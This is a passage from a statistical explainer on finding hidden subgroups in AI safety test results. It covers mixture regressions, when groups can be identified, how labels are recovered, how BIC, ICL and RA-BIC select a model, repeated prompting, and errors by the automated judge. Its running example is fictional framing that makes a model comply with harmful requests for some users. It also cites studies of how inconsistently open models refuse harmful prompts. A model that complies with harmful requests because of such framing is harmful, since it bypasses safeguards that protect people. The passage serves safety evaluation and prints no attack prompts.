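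Assumptions narrow the range only a little. Suppose both groups fail 2% of the time on plain requests and framing has no effect on group A. Group B's share of units times the increase in its failure rate must then equal 0.9 percentage points. Because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, group B must contain at least 0.9% of units, but it could contain all of them.

Adding features gives the evaluator more failure rates. With t yes-or-no tags there are 2^t combinations, each with its own failure rate. A two-group model has 2t + 3 unknowns, made up of an intercept and t coefficients for each group, plus the groups' relative size. Three tags are still too few, because they give 8 rates for 9 unknowns, while four tags give 16 rates for 11 unknowns. Having at least as many rates as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient, and some groups remain undetermined however many feature values the evaluator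 observes.

### Opposite triggers can cancel exactly

The logistic curve is symmetric, so σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. Li and colleagues point out what this means for a mixture. If half of the units have coefficients b, the other half have −b, and there is no intercept, then the average failure rate is

½σ(x·b) + ½σ(−x·b) = ½

at every x. A feature may strongly raise failures in one group and strongly lower them in the other, yet the results look like coin tosses unrelated to any feature.

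With continuous scores, EM can still estimate such groups from the extra spread of the scores. The average of a pass-or-fail outcome determines its variance, so there is no separate spread to measure.

Unequal shares don't solve the problem. If 70% of units have coefficients b and 30% have −b, the average failure rate is 0.3 + 0.4σ(x·b). The rate is the same if 40% have coefficients b and the other 60% fail half the time whatever their features are. The evaluator could not tell whether a minority reacts to the features in the opposite way or a majority doesn't react to them.

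Exact cancellation should be rare in safety tests, because it requires an average failure rate of 50% where the features are zero. Suppose instead that both groups fail 2% of the time at x = 0, and that each unit of x adds 1 to the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), in one group and subtracts 1 in the other. The opposite effects then give the average failure rate a visible U-shape, rising from 2% at x = 0 to 3.0% at x = ±1 and 6.7% at x = ±2.

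Even so, the U-shape doesn't prove there are two groups. A single regression that includes x² as a feature could produce much the same curve, and a flexible enough regression can reproduce the average of any mixture. With one outcome per unit, the evidence for separate groups therefore depends on assuming that each group's log-odds change linearly with the recorded features. If that assumption is wrong, the fitted model may have two groups where there is only one curved relationship.

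### Why hard assignment finds a perfect and useless answer

Hard assignment does even worse, because it can reach zero error on any pass-or-fail dataset with one outcome per unit. If it puts every failure in one group and every pass in the other, one regression predicts certain failure and the other predicts certain success, but the group labels only repeat the outcomes.

The algorithm can end up here even without a bad start. Suppose it assigns each unit to whichever of two logistic regressions gives the unit's outcome the higher probability. A failure then goes to the regression with the higher predicted failure rate at that x, and a pass goes to the other. If one regression predicts a higher failure rate than the other for every request, the first round splits the data exactly into failures and passes.

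If the curves cross, the first group gets the failures on one side of the crossing and the passes on the other, and the second group gets the rest. A steep enough regression predicts each group perfectly. Apart from ties, a single round therefore leads to a perfect fit from any two different starting regressions, including the true ones.

Classification EM, which also takes group sizes into account, fails differently on the fiction example. Even the framed requests that fail probably belong to group A, so the method assigns every unit to group A and leaves group B empty.

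Ordinary EM gains nothing from the useless split, because it scores a fit by the failure probability averaged over the groups. Suppose the overall failure rate is f, and the split puts a share f of requests in a group that always fails and the rest in a group that never fails. Averaged over the two groups, the predicted failure probability is f for every request, so the split fits no better than a regression with only an intercept.

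Grün and Leisch found the same danger in data on 2,798 purchases of four kinds of ketchup by 300 households. If the data didn't record which household made each purchase, a four-group model could put the purchases of each kind in a separate group.

### Which features make the groups identifiable

Observing many values of a feature is one way to make the groups identifiable. Follmann and Lambert proved in 1991 that when a single feature takes q distinct values, one outcome per unit can determine K groups if K ≤ √(q + 2) − 1. Two groups therefore need 7 values and three need 14. Kaptein and Ketelaar report this bound in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) and note that even 100 values guarantee identifiability for only nine groups.

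Grün and Leisch make clear that the theorem covers only groups with different intercepts and the same triggers. Kaptein and Ketelaar cite it to support a model in which all the coefficients vary, which the theorem doesn't cover.

For groups with different triggers, the relevant results are in *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (Auder, Gassiat and Loum, 2018). Their conditions concern the direction of each group's coefficient vector, excluding the intercept. The direction gives the relative importance of the features but not the strength of their effect. The results also require continuous features that can take any value.

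| Outcomes per unit | Condition on the groups' directions | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|---|
| One | All different, and no two exactly opposite | The number of groups and their directions |
| One | Linearly independent | Everything, including shares, intercepts and strengths |
| Three or more | All different, and no two exactly opposite | Everything |

Linear independence requires at least as many continuous features as groups. When linear independence holds, the data also determine the shape of the curve that links features to failures, so the evaluator needn't assume a logistic curve. The evaluator can add yes-or-no tags to the model if they are not redundant, but the continuous features must still satisfy the conditions in the table.

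Many plausible safety slices don't meet these conditions. In the fiction example, no feature affects group A, so its coefficients have no direction. If the groups respond alike to continuous features such as length and differ only in how they respond to the fiction tag, their coefficients on the continuous features have the same direction. The theorems leave open whether pass-or-fail results can determine such groups.

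Li and colleagues' more recent result shows that one outcome per unit is enough to determine any finite number of groups, if no coefficient vector is zero and no two are exactly opposite. It does not require linear independence, so there can be more groups than features. The features must also vary continuously in a region around zero. As stated, the result doesn't cover a model with an intercept, because an intercept acts as a feature that always equals 1 and so never comes near zero.

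Identifiability also doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a realistic amount of data. Auder and colleagues simulated three groups with ten features, using coefficients as large as 4. With 5,000 records, a standard maximum-likelihood program failed in about a third of runs. Their method, which matches averages of the outcome multiplied by up to three features at a time, avoided those failures but still had large errors at that sample size.

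### How many outcomes per unit are enough

Several outcomes from the same unit give information that single outcomes can't. If an evaluator sends each prompt m times, the failure counts show how failure rates vary across prompts as well as their average. The counts determine the averages of p, p², …, p^m, where p is a prompt's failure rate.

A mixture of K groups has 2K − 1 unknowns: K failure rates and K − 1 free shares. Grün and Leisch cite the classical result that m ≥ 2K − 1 outcomes per unit are necessary and sufficient to determine any mixture of up to K groups without using the features. Do and colleagues write the same condition as 2K ≤ m + 1. When it holds and the evaluator knows the number of groups, the error in the estimated rates and shares shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of units.

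An evaluator usually knows only an upper limit, K, on the number of groups. In that case, Do and colleagues require 3K < m + 1 and guarantee a slower rate of about n^(−1/4).

| Groups (K) | Outcomes needed to determine the groups | Outcomes needed for the n^(−1/4) guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |

The strict inequality in the second condition seems slightly stronger than necessary. The proof needs a polynomial of degree m that can take any chosen value, slope and curvature at K points. Such a polynomial has m + 1 coefficients, so m + 1 ≥ 3K is enough. Two groups would then need five outcomes instead of six.

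These bounds apply to units that share the same features. The evaluator still has to link the groups across different feature values, and repetition alone doesn't do that. Grün and Leisch showed this with two groups of equal size whose intercepts and slopes were (−2, 4) and (2, −4). As x goes from 0 to 1, the failure rate rises from 12% to 88% in the first group and falls from 88% to 12% in the second.

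With one outcome per unit, the two groups' failure rates average 50% at every value of x, so the data look like they come from a single group. With ten outcomes per unit, two groups become visible because most units fail either very rarely or nearly always. But if x takes only the values 0 and 1, and each unit appears at only one of them, the data fit equally well with a second description, in which one group fails 12% of the time, the other fails 88% of the time, and x has no effect on either. When Grün and Leisch fitted 100 simulated datasets, the estimates were split between the two descriptions. With five values of x, the estimates clustered around the true description.

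Observing the same unit at several feature values also helps, because all of its outcomes must belong to one group. If a user sends both plain and framed requests, the evaluator can see which failure rate on plain requests goes with which failure rate on framed ones.

Grün and Leisch checked the ketchup data against these requirements. A four-group model needs seven purchases by one household under the same conditions, and only 9% of the combinations of household and conditions had that many, even after the researchers sorted prices into three classes. This was still enough, because many households had at least two such combinations. All five random starts of EM reached the same best fit in 75% of the datasets simulated from the fitted model. That share fell to 3% when the researchers divided each household's purchases among eight artificial households.

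### Why the average is easier to estimate than the groups

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose the number of groups can instead estimate the distribution of coefficients, using the nonparametric method of Li and colleagues. The algorithm starts with many random coefficient vectors, 64 in their standard simulation. It then repeatedly moves each vector in the direction that increases the likelihood and finds the best weights for the new positions. With enough vectors, the likelihood provably converges to its highest possible value on any dataset, if the evaluator limits the size of the coefficients.

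The fitted failure probabilities are unique for the observed requests, but more than one set of groups may produce them. The likelihood depends on the distribution of coefficients only through the average failure probability at each observed x, so all distributions with the same averages have the same likelihood. The number of coefficient vectors with positive weight is therefore not an estimate of the number of groups.

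Li and colleagues proved that, if the coefficients are bounded, the squared error of the average failure function shrinks at a rate of (log n)^(d+1)/n, where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. Apart from the logarithm, this is as fast as ordinary regression, even though the method assumes nothing about the groups. But with three features and a realistic 10,000 records, (log n)^(d+1) is about 7,200. The rate is then about 0.72, which guarantees very little, although the method may do much better in practice.

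The average of the groups' logistic curves is easy to estimate because each curve is smooth. The average is therefore close to a polynomial of modest degree, so the data have to determine relatively few numbers. The same smoothness means that very different groups can have almost the same average. To get from a small error in the average to a small error in the groups, Li and colleagues need the groups' coefficients to be far enough from zero, from each other and from each other's negatives. Their guarantee may weaken as those distances shrink.

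Rare failures make the groups harder to determine. Suppose that in the fiction example each standard deviation of extra length adds 1 to the log-odds of failure in both groups. Among framed requests, the groups then differ only in their intercepts, so by Follmann and Lambert's theorem, seven different lengths are enough to determine the groups. But when failures are rare, σ(t) is close to e^t, and a sum of exponentials with the same slope is another exponential. The mixture therefore looks almost exactly like a single logistic regression.

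At average length, the mixture gives a failure rate of 2.90%. A single logistic regression that matches the mixture's failure rates at one standard deviation above and below average length gives 2.85%. The evaluator would need about 470,000 framed requests of average length for this gap to be twice its standard error, even if the failure rates at the other two lengths were known exactly.

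## Why can a second group be detected while its members stay unknown?

Even when the data determine the groups, the label of any one unit may be little better than a guess, because the evidence for it comes only from that unit's own features and outcomes. If an evaluator knows the true coefficients and the share of units in each group, neither a better algorithm nor testing other units can remove any sorting errors that remain.

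### Sorting by a continuous score

Suppose two groups are equally common and their scores are continuous, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. At features x, the two regression lines are |x·Δ| apart, where Δ = β₁ − β₂. The best rule assigns each unit to the nearer line, and it misclassifies a unit when noise pushes the unit's score past the midpoint between the lines.

If the features are independent and standard normal, x·Δ is normal with standard deviation ρ, the separation. Write x·Δ = ρZ, and let W be the noise towards the other line divided by σ, so that Z and W are independent standard normal variables. The rule then fails when W > (ρ/2σ)|Z|. The point (Z, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the failures fill a wedge around the vertical axis that extends arctan(2σ/ρ) to each side. Dividing the wedge's angle by the full circle gives

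error = (1/π) arctan(2σ/ρ)

The table compares this with the error for two ordinary bell-curve clusters whose centres are ρ apart.

| Separation | Sorting error, two regressions | Sorting error, two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 35% | 31% |
| 2σ | 25% | 16% |
| 4σ | 15% | 2.3% |
| 10σ | 6.3% | below 0.0001% |

Regression lines cross, unlike clusters, which are the same distance apart for every unit. Near the crossing, both lines predict nearly the same score, so the score is little help in telling which group a unit belongs to. Even at a separation of 10σ, about 16% of units have features at which the lines are less than 2σ apart. Once the sorting error is small, halving it requires doubling the separation.

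Published bounds show the same contrast between clusters and crossing lines. For clusters, *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) shows that the smallest achievable error is close to that of random guessing when the noise dominates, and falls exponentially as the separation between clusters grows. For points scattered around crossing lines, *Consistent line clustering using geometric hypergraphs* (2025) proves that no method can make the error fall faster than some power of the ratio of noise to line length.

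Learning the coefficients better doesn't remove this error. *Global Convergence of Online Identification for Mixed Linear Regression* (2023) analyses an algorithm that updates its estimates as each record arrives. With unlimited data, its guaranteed share of correct labels is the same as for someone who knew the coefficients from the start. That guarantee is loose. For standard normal features and a separation of 10σ, the guaranteed share is 80%, while the exact share from the table is about 94%.

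Researchers who want only the coefficients can accept not knowing which group each observation belongs to. *A Convex Formulation for Mixed Regression with Two Components* (2013) aims to recover the two coefficient vectors and notes that, with noise, the correct labels are generally irrecoverable. In clustering simulations from *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015), when two components overlapped almost entirely, the estimated parameters were close to the truth, but the method allocated only 70% to 77% of observations correctly.

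### Sorting by one pass-or-fail outcome

Suppose two equally common groups fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is larger. The best rule puts every failure in group 1 and every pass in group 2. It is right about a share p₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − p₂ of group 2, so its accuracy is

½p₁ + ½(1 − p₂) = ½ + |p₁ − p₂|/2

When two groups are equally common, guessing labels 50% of requests correctly, and using the outcome adds only half the gap between the groups' failure rates. If the two groups in the fiction example were equally common, with framed requests failing 20% of the time in one and 2% in the other, the best rule would label 59% of those requests correctly. Accuracy of 90% would require a gap of 80 percentage points.

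When the groups differ in size, the outcome must also be strong enough evidence to outweigh that difference. In the actual example, group B contains only 5% of units, and a failure on a framed request raises the probability of B only to about 34%. The most accurate rule therefore assigns every unit to group A, which is correct for 95% of units but identifies no members of B. A failure would make B the more likely group only if B failed on more than 38% of framed requests or contained more than 9% of units.

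Overall accuracy may be the wrong goal if missing a member is worse than a false alarm. With 10,000 units, an evaluator who reviewed all 145 failing framed requests would find about 50 members of B, compared with about 7 in a random sample of 145, but would miss the other 450 or so.

Small groups also shrink in real data when analysts assign each unit to its most probable group. *Alcohol craving under stress in healthy young men*, a laboratory study, fitted regression mixtures to the effect of stress on craving. Its preferred model had two groups, and a three-group model served as a check. In the three-group model, the smallest group had an estimated share of 16%, but it was the most probable group for only 7.8% of the men.

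These calculations assume that membership is unrelated to the features. If the groups differ in the kinds of requests they contain, the features also give evidence of membership. *Regularized joint mixture models* (2019) models the distribution of the features together with the regressions, on the grounds that small differences between regressions can make subgroups hard or impossible to recover.

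### Why more units help only with detection

It can be obvious from the data as a whole that a second group exists, even when it is unclear which prompts belong to it. Suppose an evaluator sends each prompt twice. Half of the prompts fail 40% of the time and the other half fail 60% of the time, and no recorded feature distinguishes the two halves.

If all prompts failed 50% of the time, the two outcomes for a prompt would agree half the time. In the mixture, they agree 52% of the time, because 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator would expect 20 extra agreements, not much more than the standard error of 16. With 10,000 prompts, the expected excess is 200 and the standard error is 50, so the evidence against a single failure rate is strong.

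To label the prompts, the evaluator can put those that failed twice in the 60% group, put those that passed twice in the 40% group, and guess for the rest. These labels are right 60% of the time, whether there are 1,000 prompts or 10 million.

If the gap is halved, so that the groups fail 45% and 55% of the time, the excess agreement falls from 2 percentage points to 0.5, and the evaluator needs 16 times as many prompts to reach the same strength of evidence. Label accuracy falls only from 60% to 55%. With 160,000 prompts, the evaluator could detect the second group as firmly as before, but the labels would be nearly random. A larger sample makes weaker differences detectable, but the labels are hardest to recover when the difference is weak.

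*The Impact of Imposing Equality Constraints on Residual Variances Across Classes* puts the sample needed for a stable regression mixture at more than 3,000. A sample of that size makes the estimated coefficients more stable, but it can't make the group labels more accurate than they could be if the coefficients were known.

### Detectability and recoverability

Hayashida and Sugasawa derive the general version of this result for pass-or-fail data with m outcomes per unit. They start with the total information in the outcomes and labels together. This measures how far the true two-group model is from the best description in which both groups follow the same regression. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

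total = D + R

Detectability, D, is the average log-likelihood per unit that an evaluator loses by fitting the best single regression to the outcomes. Recoverability, R, is the average amount by which a unit's outcomes reduce the uncertainty about its label. Before the evaluator sees any outcomes, that uncertainty is h(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π), where π is the mixing weight of group 1.

The proof uses the fact that the joint probability of an outcome and a label is the probability of the outcome times the probability of the label given the outcome. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. When both groups follow the same regression, an outcome carries no information about the label, so the label's probability given the outcome is the mixing weight. The second term of the sum therefore measures how far the outcome moves the label's probability from that weight, and its average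 is R.

In the fiction example, with one reply per unit and half of the requests framed, h(π) is 0.199 and R is about 0.0065, so a reply removes about 3% of the uncertainty about its unit's group. D is exactly zero because a single logistic regression can reproduce both failure rates, 2% and 2.9%.

When the separation ρ is small, the two parts follow different laws:

D ≈ J_m ρ⁴ and R ≈ m ξ ρ²

Halving the separation divides detectability, D, by 16 and recoverability, R, by 4. When the separation is small, a single unit therefore gives very little evidence of whether there are two groups, but that evidence adds up over n units to nD. R doesn't add up across units, because each unit has its own label. If the separation shrinks slightly more slowly than (log n/n)^(1/4) as the sample grows, the evidence for two groups becomes overwhelming, while the best possible labels become no better than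 putting every unit in the larger group.

The constant J_m equals mκ + m(m − 1)λ/4. The κ term comes from the average failure rate, which doesn't quite follow a logistic curve when there are two groups. The λ term comes from pairs of outcomes for the same unit, like the agreements in the example above, and is zero when each unit has only one outcome (m = 1). In Hayashida and Sugasawa's calculations, J_m was 0.00027 for one outcome per unit, 0.0053 for two and 0.217 for ten. Going from one outcome to two made detection about 20 times easier per unit, but only doubled the information about the label.

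They then held the separation at 0.35 and varied the number of units and the number of outcomes. "Best possible accuracy" is the share of labels that someone who knew the true coefficients would get right.

| Outcomes per unit | Units | Best possible accuracy | Runs in which BIC selected two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 53.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 53.2% | 0% |
| 50 | 300 | 67.0% | 76% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 67.1% | 100% |

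By the formula for one outcome, 53.2% corresponds to an average gap of 6.4 percentage points between the groups' failure rates. With 50 outcomes per unit, increasing the sample from 300 to 5,000 made detection certain but left a third of the labels wrong. With one outcome per unit, the evaluator gets neither certain detection nor two-thirds of the labels right. D was about 0.000004, so BIC would select two groups only with roughly eight million units.

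The simulated groups were equally common, and a unit with average features failed about 62% of the time. Safety slices are usually harder because the hidden group is smaller and failures are rarer. R is proportional to π(1 − π) and to p(1 − p), where p is the typical failure rate, while the λ term in D is proportional to the square of each. For a group with 5% of the units and failure rates near 2%, the same small separation would give about 1/60 as much information about each label and about 1/4,000 as much evidence from pairs of outcomes.

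Continuous scores follow the same fourth-power and second-power laws, but at large separations their evidence for two groups can grow without limit. A count of failures out of m takes only m + 1 values, which caps both D and R, and adding units doesn't raise either cap.

### Choosing the number of groups

Analysts usually compare two nested models with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures whether the larger model improves the fit by more than chance would explain. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018) explains why the standard version fails here. If there is really one group, the second could have zero weight and any coefficients, or any weight and the same coefficients as the first. Because the parameters are undetermined in this way, the test's usual reference distribution doesn't hold. An analyst can instead simulate many datasets from the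 one-group fit and count how often a second group improves the fit as much as it did on the real data. This is slow and somewhat biased, and Celeux and colleagues report that analysts rarely use such tests.

Most analysts use BIC instead:

BIC = −2 log L + v log n

Here L is the highest likelihood the model reaches and v is its number of parameters. With p coefficients per regression, including the intercept, a model with K groups has pK + K − 1 parameters. Hayashida and Sugasawa show that BIC selects two groups over one roughly when 2nD is larger than (p + 1) log n. This comparison doesn't measure how well group membership can be recovered, so a lower BIC for two groups isn't evidence that the group labels are accurate.

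The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a penalty for uncertain labels. In its common form,

ICL = BIC + 2E

where E is the uncertainty left in the responsibilities, summed over units. A unit that certainly belongs to one group adds nothing, and a unit split evenly between two groups adds log 2, or about 0.69.

BIC and ICL can disagree sharply. *Profiling phubbing practitioners using machine learning*, a study of people who ignore their companions for their phones, compared mixtures with one to six components. BIC was lowest for five components and ICL for one, because the five overlapped heavily. *Variable selection for model-based clustering using the integrated complete-data likelihood* (2015) simulated two real but strongly overlapping classes. BIC selected the right number in 46% of runs at the smallest sample size and in every run at the two largest. The criteria that reward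 clear labels selected a single class.

Baudry (2012), in *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood*, argues that this is not a defect of ICL. BIC finds the true number of components as the data grow, provided the true model is among the candidates, whereas ICL finds a number of groups that fit reasonably well and to which analysts can assign units with confidence. On real data, neither number is necessarily the true one. Celeux and colleagues warn that BIC often selects many components, sometimes the largest number considered, because extra components can compensate for other errors in the model.

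Hayashida and Sugasawa propose a compromise, the recoverability-aware BIC (RA-BIC):

RA-BIC = BIC + √(log n/n) · E

With 1,500 units, the weight on E is about 0.07, compared with 2 in ICL. The three criteria were tested on simulated data with two equal groups and five outcomes per unit. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the labels match the true groups, with 1 for perfect agreement and an average of 0 for random labels. Each cell gives the result for 1,500 units and then for 5,000.

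| Separation | BIC selects two | RA-BIC selects two | ICL selects two | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.008 / 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 40% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.029 / 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 99% / 100% | 9% / 93% | 0% / 0% | 0.066 / 0.075 |
| 1.1 | 100% / 100% | 84% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.104 / 0.111 |
| 1.5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.182 / 0.186 |

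For two equal groups, the index is about (2a − 1)², where a is the share of correct labels. At a separation of 0.7 with 5,000 units, BIC selected two groups every time, even though only about 60% of the labels were correct. ICL never selected two groups. At a separation of 0.9 with 1,500 units, about 87% of the original uncertainty about the labels remains, so ICL adds around 1,800 points to the two-group model's score, while RA-BIC adds around 63.

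RA-BIC is better than BIC at rejecting useless labels, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. Its penalty per unit shrinks as the sample grows. At a separation of 0.9, it selected two groups in 9% of runs with 1,500 units and in 93% with 5,000, although the labels had hardly improved and about 64% were correct in the larger sample.

RA-BIC can also give the wrong answer to a safety question, because it may discard a real group whose members are hard to identify. A developer who wants to know whether fictional framing defeats the model's safeguards for some users only needs to detect the group, not identify its members. Hayashida and Sugasawa accept this limitation, and describe the number of groups RA-BIC selects as a target for decisions, not an estimate of how many exist. BIC is more relevant to the developer's question, provided the regression model is right.

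Label uncertainty alone can't show how many groups there are, because a one-group model has no label uncertainty. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* examined 313 studies, of which 195 reported entropy, a statistic that summarises how clearly a model separates its groups. Nearly half of those still used it to choose the number of groups. Only about a fifth used it as the review recommends, to judge how accurately the chosen model classifies people.

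Hayashida and Sugasawa's proofs and simulations for RA-BIC compare only one group with two. With three or more candidates, a model with too many groups can have more confident responsibilities than the true model, so the penalty may favour the wrong model. Their theory also leaves a range of intermediate separations unresolved, and they report no tests on real data.

### Overconfident responsibilities

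The responsibilities may not show an evaluator that the labels are unreliable. The true coefficients are unknown in practice, and responsibilities calculated from estimated coefficients can look far more certain than they should. The labels can therefore be unreliable even when most responsibilities are far from 50%.

Hayashida and Sugasawa compared fitted responsibilities with those calculated from the true coefficients. The table gives the share of units with a responsibility above 0.95 for one of the two groups. The last two columns give the Brier score, the average squared difference between the responsibility for a group and the truth (1 for members, 0 for others). Lower scores are better, and assigning every unit a responsibility of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

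| Units, outcomes per unit, separation | Above 0.95, true coefficients | Above 0.95, ordinary fit | Above 0.95, corrected fit | Brier score, ordinary fit | Brier score, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 5, 0.5 | 0.2% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 0.341 | 0.261 |
| 200, 20, 0.25 | 0.3% | 23.8% | 2.0% | 0.349 | 0.288 |
| 500, 5, 0.5 | 0.2% | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0.314 | 0.256 |
| 5,000, 5, 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.255 | 0.248 |
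| 5,000, 50, 0.1 | 0.01% | 19.1% | 11.2% | 0.350 | 0.331 |

With 200 units, the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit was nearly certain about 22% to 24% of the units, although the true coefficients justified near-certainty for at most 0.3%. Its Brier scores were also worse than 0.25, the score for giving every unit a responsibility of 50%. More data can reduce this overconfidence by improving the estimated coefficients. With 5,000 units, the overconfidence had almost disappeared at a separation of 0.5, but not at 0.1.

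This happens because the fit overstates the separation between the groups. Chance patterns in a small sample look like group differences, and maximum likelihood estimation fits these patterns by moving the regressions further apart. A more thorough search can make this worse. Hayashida and Sugasawa used 20 starting points for each fit and note that extra starts often lead to solutions with a higher likelihood, more widely separated groups and more extreme responsibilities. Using many starts is still the right way to find the maximum, even though the maximum is misleading here.

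Their correction, entropy-regularised estimation, maximises log L + √(log n/n)·E, which rewards uncertain labels. They fit it with a version of EM that raises each group's term in the responsibility formula to a power slightly below 1 (about 0.86 with 200 units) before dividing by the sum. Baudry's work shows that a method that instead penalises uncertain labels can split a single group in two. Given unlimited data from one standard bell curve, a two-component fit of this kind places its centres at about −0.83 and 0.83.

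The corrected fit removes most of the false certainty in the smaller samples, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. Agreement with the true groups barely changed with five or more outcomes per unit, and the Brier score was still worse than 0.25 in most rows of the table. The correction mainly helps someone who will use the responsibilities as weights, for example to estimate the average length of prompts in a group.

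Hayashida and Sugasawa also suggest estimating R directly, by subtracting the average uncertainty in the fitted responsibilities from h(π) at the fitted mixing weight. This estimate is too high when the fitted responsibilities are overconfident. In the two settings with 200 units, the average uncertainty was 0.41 to 0.43 in the ordinary fit but about 0.66 at the true coefficients. If the fitted groups are about equal in size, the evaluator would estimate R at roughly 0.27 when it is about 0.03. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to distrust the labels, but a small sample can produce a high estimate even when the labels are unreliable.

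R is also an average over all units, so some labels may be recoverable even when R is low. An evaluator can label only the units with strong evidence. If group B in the fiction example failed on 60% of framed requests instead of 20%, a framed request that failed would have a 61% probability of belonging to B, while plain requests would still carry no information about group membership. Hayashida and Sugasawa expect selective labelling to help when the groups are moderately separated, but not when they are nearly identical.

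With one outcome per unit, the correction makes the group assignments less accurate. At a separation of 3 and 200 units, the ordinary fit gave 55% of the units a probability above 95% of belonging to one group, compared with 5.7% of units when the true coefficients were used. The corrected fit reduced that share to 0.5%, but agreement with the true groups fell from 0.067 to 0.012. Hayashida and Sugasawa therefore recommend the correction only for data with at least two outcomes per unit.

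## How much does it help to repeat a prompt or follow a user?

An evaluator who wants more reliable labels needs more outcomes from each unit, and can get them by sending the same prompt many times or by following one user across many different requests.

Repeating a prompt holds its features fixed. Twenty replies to one framed prompt give a fair estimate of that prompt's failure probability, but they can't show whether the framing matters, because the prompt never appears without it. A user who sends both plain and framed requests provides that comparison, so their data also help estimate that user's slopes (the coefficients on the features). An evaluator can get the same comparison for prompts by writing a plain and a framed version of each request and treating the underlying request as the unit of analysis.

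Varied requests also make units easier to sort. The table gives the share of units that the best rule puts in the wrong group. It uses the earlier case of two equally common groups with continuous scores, independent and normally distributed features, and a separation equal to the noise.

| Scores per unit | One prompt repeated | Varied requests from one user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% |
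| 20 | 13% | 1.8% |

Averaging m repeats of one prompt divides the noise by √m, so the error becomes (1/π) arctan(2σ/(ρ√m)). The error falls slowly as m grows because repeating a prompt that lies near the point where the regression lines cross doesn't move it away from that point. By contrast, a user's 20 requests are very unlikely to all lie near the crossing.

These figures assume that a user's requests don't depend on earlier replies. In a real log, if the model refuses a plain request, the user may try again with a story around it. The framing then depends on an earlier outcome, which can bias the slopes.

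### Twenty outcomes in the fiction example

Suppose the developer collects 20 replies to framed requests from each unit. Group B contains 5% of units and fails 20% of the time, and group A fails 2% of the time. After s failures, the odds that a unit belongs to group B are

(0.05/0.95) × (0.20/0.02)^s × (0.80/0.98)^(20−s)

Each failure multiplies the odds by 10, and each safe reply multiplies them by about 0.82.

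| Failures out of 20 | Probability that the unit is in group B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 95% |

The most accurate rule is therefore to assign a unit to group B if it has three or more failures. By the binomial formula, 79% of group B's units and 0.7% of group A's have at least three. Among 10,000 units, the developer would flag 397 of the 500 in group B and 67 of the 9,500 in group A, so about 85% of the flagged units would belong to group B. With one reply per unit, the most accurate rule assigned no units to group B.

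Raising the threshold to four failures would reduce false alarms from 67 to about 6, but the developer would find only 294 members of group B.

### What breaks the rule

The calculation assumes that every unit in a group has the same failure rate, that its 20 outcomes are independent, and that the judge is always right. The table shows what happens to the rule of three when one of these assumptions fails.

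| Situation | Members of B flagged (of 500) | Members of A flagged (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 397 | 67 |
| Failure rates vary within group A | 397 | 455 |
| Outcomes come in four batches of five identical results | 295 | 738 |
| Judge misses 24% of failures and flags 1% of safe replies at random | 321 | 123 |
| Judge always misreads the replies to 1% of group A's prompts | 397 | 161 |

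In the second row, group A still fails 2% of the time on average, but failure rates vary between its units. They follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Most of group A's units almost never fail, but about one in twenty fails more than 10% of the time. As a result, more than half of the flagged units are false alarms. If group B didn't exist, the rule would still flag 479 of 10,000 units, slightly more than the 464 it flags in the original example, so the number of flagged units is no evidence of a second group.

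The third row is an extreme case of dependence, which could arise if each user's 20 requests came from four conversations and the model, once it had complied, kept complying until the conversation ended. The 20 outcomes would then carry only as much information as four. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each reply as an independent trial but warns that shared model state or temporary server conditions can correlate replies, which would make the estimates of uncertainty too low.

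Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured the 24% rate of missed failures by comparing their automated judge with a human annotator on 200 replies. The judge caught 76% of the failures the human saw, and about one in five of the replies it labelled as failures were acceptable to the human. The 1% false-alarm rate in the table is an assumption.

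Collecting more replies per unit reduces the harm from random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the same kind of reply every time. With 50 replies per unit and a threshold of six failures, only about 5 members of group A would be flagged by chance, but the 95 prompts the judge always misreads would still be flagged.

### What repeated testing of real models has found

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt under 20 settings, combining four temperatures (which control how random the model's word choices are) with five random seeds. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies.

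Some of these changes have little to do with safety. The average across models was 24.9%, and it fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe and to 11.4% when he counted it as safe. The judge also caused some changes by labelling identical replies differently. At temperature 0, this happened for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies, and for 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1.

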